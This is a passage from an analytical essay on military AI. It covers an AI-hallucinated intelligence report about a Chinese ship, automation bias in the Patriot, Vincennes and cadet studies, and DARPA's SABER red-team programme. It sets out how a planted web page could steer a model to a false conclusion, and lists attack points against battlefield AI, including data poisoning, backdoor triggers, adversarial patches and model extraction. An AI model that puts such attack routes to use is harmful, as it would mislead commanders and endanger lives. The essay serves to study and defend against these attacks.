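Within two days of the story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations of this incident and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that the senators want inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access. Their letter cites public reports and refers only to "potential AI-hallucination". It doesn't confirm CNN's account, even though Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee.

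### How a guess became a report

Nobody has published the chatbot's reasoning, but an invented example shows how a model can draw a false conclusion from true documents. Suppose the manifest lists "industrial pumps", an intercepted call identifies the firm that ordered them, and a website says that the firm once supplied a nuclear laboratory. All three statements could be true of an ordinary delivery to a water company. A model that reads them together may write that the ship is carrying nuclear equipment, because that claim connects all three, even though none of the documents states it.

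The wording of a question can push a chatbot's answer in the same direction. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, which summarises an opinion article, points out that people ask chatbots questions shaped by what they already believe. The United States was fighting a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions at the time, so an analyst could reasonably have asked whether a cargo could serve a weapons programme. That possibility could then easily have been reported as fact.

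At this point, it can become impossible to trace the conclusion back to the evidence. An officer who reads "industrial pumps" on a manifest can consider what else the pumps might be for, but one who reads "components of a nuclear weapons programme" cannot, because that phrase gives the conclusion without naming the item it was drawn from.

Fortune (2024) describes older CIA programs that alerted analysts outside working hours to a possible development. For security reasons, the alerts could not describe what had happened, so analysts had to come in and read the evidence themselves. Officials said at the time that generative AI would assist human analysts and never replace them. The ship report formally met that condition, since a human analyst handled it at every stage.

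Finally, the report's format gave the finding authority. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the finished product as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Their trust has a basis, because writing such a report normally takes a trained person who has weighed the sources. But a chatbot can produce the same format without that work, so the format is no longer strong evidence that anyone has done it.

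Intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. In 2026, AI may mainly have made the mistake happen faster. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that one of CNN's sources said AI gets people to a bad idea faster. Some long-serving officials also told CNN that the tools have put analysts under pressure to publish sooner. Several sources thought younger analysts trust the tools too readily, a tendency that experiments on automation bias can test more directly.

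### Why the second AI step added no evidence

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one ship in 1,000 on this route carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Suppose also that the chatbot flags half of the ships that carry such parts and 5 percent of those that don't. A flag is then ten times as likely for a guilty ship as for an innocent one. Bayes' rule says how far it should move an analyst:

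odds after the finding = odds before × (chance of the finding if the parts are aboard / chance of the finding if they are not)

The odds that the ship is guilty start at 1 to 999 and rise to 10 to 999 once the chatbot flags it, which is a probability of about 1 percent. Counting ships gives the same answer, because among 1,000 ships the chatbot would flag about 50 innocent ones and have an even chance of flagging the guilty one.

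The analyst then asks AI to put the finding into standard form. The AI works only from the finding, so given that finding, the chance of a tidy report is the same whether or not the parts are aboard. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 1 percent.

A reader who doesn't know where the report came from may treat it as a second finding and multiply by ten again. If another office summarises the report in its own briefing, somebody may count the briefing as another finding.

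| What the reader counts as separate findings | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the parts are aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.1% |
| The chatbot's answer | 10 | 1% |
| The answer and the formatted report | 100 | 9% |
| The answer, the report and another office's summary | 1,000 | 50% |

Only the 1 percent figure is correct after the chatbot has answered. Treating copies of one claim as separate pieces of evidence is called false corroboration. It can make an unlikely claim seem as likely as not, even though no one has learned anything new about the ship. CNN's account doesn't show that any officer counted the finding twice. People may have believed the report simply because it presented a guess as a fact.

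A second chatbot adds little evidence if it shares the first one's faults. Suppose another headquarters gives the same files to a tool built on the same model. Once the first tool has flagged a ship, the second also flags it 90 percent of the time if the parts are aboard and 80 percent of the time if they aren't, because it misreads the same line. The second flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability that the parts are aboard from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. The article that HeadTopics summarises warns that if the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department all rely on the same few models, their assessments may agree without being independent.

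Something similar happened in news coverage of the incident, without a chatbot. Ynet attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* attributes the two famous phrases to two different people, and its headline changes components to "nuclear arms on board". All of these articles trace back to CNN, but someone who read several of them could easily think the evidence was broader than it is.

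### The same route for a planted document

An enemy could have produced a report like this one on purpose. In the invented example, the weakest document is the website that connects the buyer to a nuclear laboratory, and anyone can put up a website. A country that wanted to draw American forces away from Iran, or to set Washington against Beijing, could post one false page about a real company. The page would only have to supply the missing step in an inference the model was already likely to make, so it would not need hidden instructions like those in planted documents that hijack a model.

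The secret intercepts would then help the attacker, even if they showed only that the company had bought pumps. A claim based on "open-source and signals intelligence" sounds as though two independent methods agree, so it would invite less suspicion than one based on an anonymous website alone.

Nothing in the public account suggests that an enemy was involved. But a chatbot's invention and an enemy's planted claim could look the same to an analyst, since both appear as a fluent paragraph with a confident conclusion. Asking the chatbot again would only partly distinguish them. A random invention will probably change from one answer to the next, but the chatbot will keep repeating a claim that comes from a planted page or from a genuine document it consistently misreads.

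The reliable way to tell a hallucination from a planted page is to check the documents. If no document links the buyer to a weapons programme, the model made up the link. If one does, someone has to find out who wrote it and when. A hallucination calls for a warning about the tool, but a planted page may be misleading analysts who use other tools, and it could stay in place if the inquiry stops at "the AI got it wrong".

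### Sources, labels and a second look

Linking each claim to its source would have helped most at the point where the sources could no longer be traced. Each link should lead to the exact passage, since a chatbot can cite a real document that does not support its claim. The report should also label any inference that no single document states. For the invented ship, the writer would have had to put "industrial pumps" beside "nuclear components", and the mismatch would have been hard to miss.

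Secrecy makes this harder. An officer planning a boarding may not have clearance to open the link to the intercept behind a claim. Someone with clearance would then have to read the intercept and confirm that it supports the claim.

Labeling AI-written passages takes less effort but is a weaker safeguard. In this case, a label might have prompted the closer look before any aircraft took off. But with so many staff now using chatbots, most reports could soon carry a label, and readers would stop noticing it. A label that read only "written with AI" would also not distinguish between the analyst's two uses of the chatbot. Formatting a sound finding does little harm, but identifying the cargo was the step that went wrong. A useful label would therefore specify what the AI did.

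The best protection is for a second person to review the raw evidence without seeing the first conclusion. In the same illustration, suppose this reader would confirm 90 percent of real cases and wrongly confirm 5 percent of false ones. If the reader finds nothing, the odds shrink by a factor of 0.10/0.95, and the probability falls from 1 percent back to its starting value of about 0.1 percent. If the reader finds support, the odds grow eighteenfold and the probability rises to 15 percent. Even then the ship is probably innocent, and a commander might prefer to have it inspected in a friendly port, as happened with the *Yinhe*, rather than send armed troops aboard at sea.

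Armed forces could not do this for every document, but they could do it for the few reports that might lead to the use of force. The second reader could work while the boarding party prepares, so the check need not cause much delay. The senators go further and ask for rules strict enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", which no human staff has achieved for its own errors.

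Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and have no common standard for verifying the output. A shared verification standard would help, but a single shared tool would bring back the problem of shared faults.

### What stopped the boarding

Officials called off the operation just before it was due to begin, after examining the report. Public accounts don't identify the officials or explain why they examined it. The review may have been required, or one person may have found the claim odd. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who sees a general risk in putting speed ahead of verification.

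The timing suggests luck more than design. A check for false intelligence should come before the report goes out, or at the latest before aircraft take off. If this was a planned safeguard, it came so late that a delay of perhaps an hour could have put armed Americans on a Chinese ship. It also helped that the target was Chinese, because a mission that could start a war with a nuclear power gets attention from senior people. A report about a truck in the desert might not have. The Minab strike went ahead even though commanders had, according to CNN, been warned that the intelligence was badly out of date.

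CNN's source also said that similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since they began using the tools. If a late check catches nine in ten false reports, and ten such reports get as far as a planned operation, the chance that at least one gets past the check is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The public would be less likely to hear that the missed report was an AI error. Officials traced the ship report to a chatbot because somebody doubted it in time, but after a strike nobody may have a reason to investigate where the report came from.

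## Whether officers trust AI advice too much or too little

Military crews have mistakenly shot down aircraft both because they trusted a system that was wrong and because they misread one that was right. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries destroyed two allied jets that their software had classified as missiles. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for a diving fighter and shot it down. The Patriot case can serve as an example of automation bias and the *Vincennes* case as one of algorithm aversion, though the official investigations support the first label much better than the second.

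### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire with little human input. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles. The other two killed three airmen, after the software misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

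*Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004) reported that the crew that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the jet's transponder, a radio that identifies an aircraft to its own side, had failed. Investigators concluded that the crew that fired had followed the rules of engagement, and they found no negligence.

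Patriot's operating rules were part of the problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties. The board also blamed friend-or-foe equipment that had already performed badly in exercises, and poor communications that could leave a battery without other units' data.

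As with Lavender's list, the important measure was how often the label was right. American units fired at only 11 targets, and two of them (18 percent) were friendly. A crew could reasonably have thought the software almost perfect, though, because two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. The operators showed automation bias that the Army had taught them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the Army did not cover this in the crews' training. The system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills rather than judgement, and units often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

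### What the *Vincennes* crew misread

In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, writes that the Aegis combat system on the *Vincennes* collected accurate data. But identifying an aircraft's type was the crew's job, and nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do it. The official record therefore doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the system correctly identified an airliner and the crew overrode it.

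The crew made two main errors. First, an operator checking the aircraft's transponder signal picked up a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had set the equipment to listen at the distance of Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport where the flight began, and had to move this setting by hand as the airliner flew on.

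In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another crew member reported that the aircraft was losing height, but it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet. Investigators could not explain this error. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, and the aircraft kept approaching without answering the ship's warnings. Crowe doubted that a correct altitude report would have changed the decision.

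The crew therefore had no machine recommendation to reject. They misread accurate data as showing what they feared, which is a bias, but not algorithm aversion. The error also spread beyond the ship. In his first public statement, Crowe said the airliner was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

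Kahn and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

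The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
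| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The paper also reports that when the AI's advice was wrong, civilians followed it 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent. These figures come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The unadjusted rates are similar, at 18.0 percent for civilians (143 of 796 rounds) and 7.8 percent for cadets (20 of 258). All these rates are about twice as high as the earlier figures because they include only the rounds with wrong advice, which were about half of the total. They measure risk better, since nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right.

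The same correction reveals a problem in the figures for rejecting correct advice. If cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, 229 rejections would be 89 percent. But cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in these rounds, their first answer was already right in about 199 of the 258, leaving only 59 in which they could have rejected correct advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. If it also includes agreement, it is weak evidence of whether people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, or whether cadets and civilians do so equally.

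The gap in following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Civilians were right only 52 percent of the time in practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the cadets may have followed wrong advice less often because they were better at recognising aircraft. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also did the task three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The experiment does not cover errors of omission.

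### How much trust accuracy warrants

Calling trust excessive requires a standard. Suppose an officer answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *q* and a machine does so with probability *a*. If their errors are independent and they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

chance that the machine is right = *a*(1 − *q*) / [*a*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *a*)]

For an officer who is right 77 percent of the time, like the cadets in practice, the results are as follows.

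| Machine's accuracy | Chance that it is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23% |
| 77% | 50% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 97% |

An officer should rely on either the AI's advice or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate. In the West Point experiment, researchers made the advice right about half the time, so it was no more useful than a coin toss, and a cadet would have done best by ignoring it. This kind of experiment can show whether people trust bad advice, but not whether they would trust good advice enough.

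Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, partly because cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time for an adviser described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent for one described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. But the advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as those described as still in testing, so the description did not indicate how accurate an adviser was. The result shows that cadets take claims about testing seriously, which will help them when the claims are true, but a contractor's exaggerated claim could mislead them.

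### Soldiers who held back

Israeli soldiers leaned towards distrust of AI advice in the largest military experiment so far. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, a team that included Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes. Shereshevsky reports that they approved more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. He also reports that more detail about the information closed the gap, but the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, says only that explanations reduced the aversion.

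The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. But comparing approval rates for strikes proposed by officers and by software doesn't show whether soldiers approved too many strikes overall. Suppose 60 percent of the strikes proposed by each source deserve approval, and soldiers approve 80 percent of those from officers and 70 percent of those from software. They would look averse to the software while still trusting it too much. An explanation of the software's advice that raised its approval rate from 70 to 80 percent would close the gap with officers but make the decisions worse.

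In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 81 Australian officer cadets watched short films as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun, with orders to shoot only someone with clear hostile intent. Some films had labels like those a recognition model produces, either right or wrong, and others had none. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly.

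The cadets had room to benefit from correct labels. In the sharper version of one scene, the study's statistical model implies that they chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the approaching person carried a rifle, but only 29 percent when the person carried a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels did not measurably reduce these shootings, perhaps partly because the researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong. With 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

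Paul Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in 2023, showing them descriptions of AI systems that differed in several features. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports that technical, operational and oversight considerations all affected the officers' willingness to work with AI. It also cites a 2017 finding, disputed by drone operators, that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Both studies measured attitudes, and people who describe themselves as cautious can still accept a bad recommendation when they are tired.

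Knowledge of AI also matters, but more of it does not steadily reduce automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the 702 civilians. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to AI advice. Automation bias was highest among those with a little more background and levelled off among those with the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets, so the sample included few people with a high level of AI knowledge.

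### Why lawyers still expect rubber-stamping

Legal and ethical scholars have been more worried that officers will defer to AI. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that operators could become passive recipients of a machine's output. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on computer models could displace the judgement that proportionality requires. Proportionality is the rule in the law of war against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. Weighing harm against gain depends on context that a model's score leaves out.

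Shereshevsky objects that such scholars often assume deference without evidence from the battlefield. But other professions provide plenty of evidence of deference, much of it collected in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). In one flight simulator, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. In a trust game, people first judged whether another player would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6 percent cooperated anyway without advice, compared with 44 percent when an AI recommended it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

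Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't look at available evidence against the advice, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the advice anyway. The trust game is an example of the strong kind. The weak kind is unlikely in the military experiments, because participants have the evidence in front of them and nothing else to do. The Australian cadets could see the person on the screen, whereas a Patriot crew saw only what the radar and its software displayed.

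### Volume, habit and orders

Officers' working conditions help reconcile these findings. Suppose a targeting officer receives 100 recommendations an hour, of which 90 are right, and needs three minutes to check each one. The officer can check only 20, which will include two of the ten wrong ones on average. The other 80 are handled under whatever rule the headquarters has set.

| Rule for unchecked recommendations | Wrong ones approved | Right ones lost |
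|---|---|---|
| Approve | 8 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 72 |

The same officer using the same machine would appear to show automation bias under the first rule and algorithm aversion under the second. A commander who wants more targets will choose the first rule. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts approved Lavender's names in seconds, with no time to check them, this was wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. Under that definition, soldiers can show no automation bias in an experiment while their army still approves targets without scrutiny.

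A short deadline alone may matter less than the workload. In a study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. Time pressure made the errors from following wrong advice larger but not more frequent. Even under time pressure, the pathologists looked at every sample, whereas the targeting officer in the example never opens 80 of the files.

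Long experience with a reliable machine is harder to reproduce in an experiment. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator handles 20 a week, the operator will see about one error a year and may not notice it. Ten rounds on a laptop can't create the habit of trust that forms over such a year. This habit would explain why the review that Kahn and colleagues cite linked consistently high accuracy to more automation bias. A good reputation can also create trust. According to Hawley, Patriot crews trusted their system because of its apparent success in 1991 and the culture that followed, although tests had shown that its classification was unreliable. But Jovchevski and colleagues note that people who see an algorithm err often avoid it, even when it still outperforms them.

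Armed forces can also order their people to defer to a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example where this is right. Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer flies the launch better and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The same deference was disastrous with the Patriot missile system, whose classification errors testers already knew about.

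Deference to AI advice can spread without an order if people put themselves at risk by disagreeing. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use software for predicting reoffending because it reduced their own professional risk, even though they did not think it was especially reliable. Officers may reason the same way, because an officer who rejects a correct warning may face an inquiry alone, but one who accepts a wrong warning can blame the system.

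A cautious officer also has no chance to assess what the software left out. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that AI-supported workflows filter the options before a commander weighs any of them. If the software highlights one building out of 50, an officer may examine that building carefully and never ask about the other 49. None of the military experiments tested this, because each presented a case that somebody had already selected.

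### Training and explanations

Training is the remedy that armed forces control most directly. After the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley recommended more expert crews and a clearer role for them in making the final firing decision. The Defense Science Board wanted simulations that included confusing situations and surprises. Both proposals address the failure in Iraq, where crews had mastered routines that did not cover a misclassified aircraft.

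The content of the training matters as much as the amount. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may have led the Australian cadets to ignore correct labels along with wrong ones. A short introductory course could have the opposite effect if it gives people only a little knowledge, the level associated with the most automation bias in Horowitz and Kahn's study. Telling a Patriot crew which flight paths the software tends to confuse with a missile's would be more useful. The crew could then doubt those tracks and trust the rest, which would reduce both excessive and insufficient trust. The developer would have to provide honest test results, and crews would need retraining whenever the software changed.

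Explanations have had mixed results. They reduced aversion among the Israeli soldiers, and National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI gave more explainable recommendations. But people in that study who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Explanations can also make people trust an aid too much. In an older experiment described by Jovchevski and colleagues, telling people why an automated aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

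An explanation is most useful when the officer can check it. "High-risk profile" gives an analyst nothing specific to check, but "flagged because he changed phones twice in March" lets the analyst ask whether the man's family fled its home that month. The second explanation would help the analyst accept a good recommendation as well as reject a bad one. It takes longer to read, though, and it lists only the evidence the software used, so the analyst can't judge from it what the software missed.

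### Stated confidence

A machine can also display how confident it is. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 percent of 80 clear radar tracks but only half of 20 unclear ones, while the officer is right 77 percent of the time on both kinds.

| Rule the officer follows | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always use own judgement | 77 |
| Always follow the machine | 86 |
| Follow the machine only on clear tracks | 91 |

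The third rule works better than always trusting or always distrusting the machine because the officer knows when to do each. The rule requires the machine's confidence to be well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time. The cadets' response to the adviser's testing record suggests that officers would pay attention to such a number. But a model computes its confidence from the same data as its answer, so an altered image or an unfamiliar landscape can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. An officer following the rule would then trust the wrong answer, and an enemy could cause this deliberately.

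### Deciding first and prompting doubt

If officers record their own judgement before they see the advice, they can't adopt the machine's answer as their first impression. This is weak protection by itself. The pathologists also judged every sample without the AI, yet they adopted its contradictory estimate in 67 of 560 cases. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and made it worse in 38. Writing down an answer might also make people defend it, which would increase aversion to the advice. None of these studies compared officers who decided first with officers who saw the advice immediately.

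Recording both the officer's answer and the machine's shows where they conflict. If an officer who is right 77 percent of the time works with a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 28 cases in 100. A second officer could review only those 28 and might catch either one's mistakes, except in the two or so cases where both are wrong. The main drawbacks are that the machine no longer saves the first officer any work on the initial judgement and that the headquarters must pay a second officer. The method also fails if the officer and the machine rely on the same outdated record, because they will then agree on the wrong answer.

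Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools designed to slow users down. A reflection machine prompts users with questions that make them reconsider their decision. A defeater presents a reason why the machine's advice may not hold. The case for these tools is mainly philosophical. A prompt that appeared every time would cast doubt on good advice as often as on bad, and officers would learn to click past it. A specific defeater has a better chance of reducing both excessive and insufficient trust, because it appears only when there is a reason for it. For example, the warning "This model was not trained on images of snow" would make an officer recheck a winter image without reducing confidence in summer ones.

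Better displays would have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the difficulty was reading the data. Crowe recommended looking at ways for the ship's large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. An operator who sees only a changing altitude number has to remember the last reading and compare, which is easy to get wrong in a gun battle. A plain word or arrow takes almost no time to read and doesn't require anyone to trust the machine's judgement more or less.

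These tools can do little if standing orders tell crews to accept the machine's classification, so the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. But a crew that must approve every shot may be too slow against a heavy missile attack. A commander could keep the automatic procedure for such attacks and require human approval when most of the traffic is friendly. The board counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile over 30 days in Iraq, which was enough time to notice that the automatic setting was unsuited to those conditions.

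## Testing, detecting attacks and falling back

Crews can distrust a machine at the right moments only if somebody has found out when it fails. Researchers have studied enemy-caused failures mostly in laboratories. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the SABER programme to study them outdoors with a red team, a group that attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

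### What GARD left behind

SABER follows an earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) introduced GARD with the example of an altered stop sign that a model read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences protected models only against attacks that their designers had defined in advance, and GARD was meant to produce more general defences.

GARD's most lasting results are tools for researchers. Those listed in DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception* include Armory, a virtual platform for testing defences, and APRICOT, a set of images containing adversarial patches. GARD also improved an existing software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. DARPA (2021) explained that users can change Armory's scenarios to see whether a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks.

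DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024 and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks and added noise. That description only compares GARD's defences with others, so a commander can't infer from it how often an attack would still succeed.

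### Eight places to attack

SABER's red team can attack anywhere between the scene in front of a sensor and the model's output. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who runs the programme, marks eight points of attack in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025).

| Point of attack | What the red team does |
|---|---|
| Surroundings, before training | Changes the scene so that the system collects misleading training data |
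| Sensors | Manipulates them directly |
| Link from sensors to database | Corrupts data on the way |
| Database | Breaks in and poisons stored data |
| Model | Alters it directly |
| Feed to the working model | Degrades the data it receives |
| Working model | Probes it to copy it or reconstruct its training data |
| Surroundings, during use | Adds a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch |

The Purdue attack on a simulated commander altered only the feed to the working model, and RAND's printed patches altered only the physical surroundings. SABER's red team can combine physical objects, calculated perturbations, computer intrusion and electronic warfare (jamming or faking signals). According to Bastian's slides, no earlier work had combined all four. Combining them could make attacks much more effective. For example, an attacker who broke into the image feed could add a perturbation made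 for each picture.

An attack counts only if it harms the AI itself. Hacking a camera to corrupt its images is allowed, but ordinary jamming or hacking that doesn't affect the AI isn't.

### Two vehicles in the field

The first set of exercises uses a self-driving ground vehicle that has to cross rough terrain. The red team tries to reduce its average speed by making its software misjudge its position or the ground ahead. The second set uses a small rotary-wing drone on reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to make the missions fail. DARPA chose two very different machines, hoping that methods that work on both will also work on others. The ground vehicle has many kinds of sensors, including cameras, radar and lidar, while the drone has a camera and sometimes a thermal sensor.

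Each set lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), every event lasts at least seven days, and the red team works on site. The team receives different amounts of information about the target, from white-box access to what DARPA calls "hidden-box" access. Comparing these conditions should show how much secrecy protects a real system, a question RAND could test only on tiny photographs. DARPA will judge the red team partly by how far it degrades the decisions of the person supervising the machine.

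Bastian's main measure is the effectiveness of the red team:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*₁*P* + *θ*₂*T* + *θ*₃*C*)

*P* is the target's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, both put on a common scale, and the three weights *θ* add up to one. The aim is to raise *R* 40 percent above its starting value by the last experiment.

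Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 8 kilometres an hour, so *P* is 0.4. If *T* and *C* are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2.14. If the red team then learns to produce the same attack in half the time at half the cost, *R* rises 56 percent to 3.33, although the vehicle is no slower than before. *R* therefore suits DARPA's purpose, which is to build a better red team, but an officer deciding whether to use the vehicle would need to see *P* separately. For the drone, Bastian's slides list the failure rate as the number to divide, and on that definition a more damaging attack would lower *R* instead of raising it.

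### What SABER leaves out

DARPA excludes language models from SABER, along with cyberattacks on the other side's command-and-control nodes. The results will therefore be of little direct use for judging the chatbot behind the cargo ship report or the models that draft plans. Bastian defended the narrower focus in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Companies already red-team language models, he said, but pay less attention to the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems. He also said earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and databases around it. Maven depends on all of these, so that part of SABER's method should be useful for command systems.

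The programme also does not cover improving the target's defences. The red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers, but someone else has to pay for and test any fixes.

By late 2026, most public news about SABER concerned contracts. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million on 1 February, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. BAE Systems received $3.9 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

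No field results appear to be public. If the programme began with the February contracts and kept to its planned four months of preparation, the ground-vehicle exercises would have started around June, and the drone exercises would follow in 2027. Much of the work is classified Secret and DARPA reviews every publication, so the most useful findings may never be released.

### Why an alarm is usually false

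A red team can't anticipate every attack, so a command also needs to notice attacks while its system is running. Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 images a day and an enemy has altered 5 of them. A detector catches 90 percent of altered images and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On an average day it raises

5 × 0.90 + 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 4.5 + 100 ≈ 104 alarms

of which 4 or 5 are real. At ten minutes per alarm, staff need about 17 hours to check them all. They can't tell from the number of alarms whether an attack is under way, because a day without one would bring about 100 and the total normally varies by about 10.

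Staff can make the detector stricter or more sensitive, at a price. The other two settings here are also illustrations.

| Detector setting | Altered images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 3.0 | 10 | 23% |
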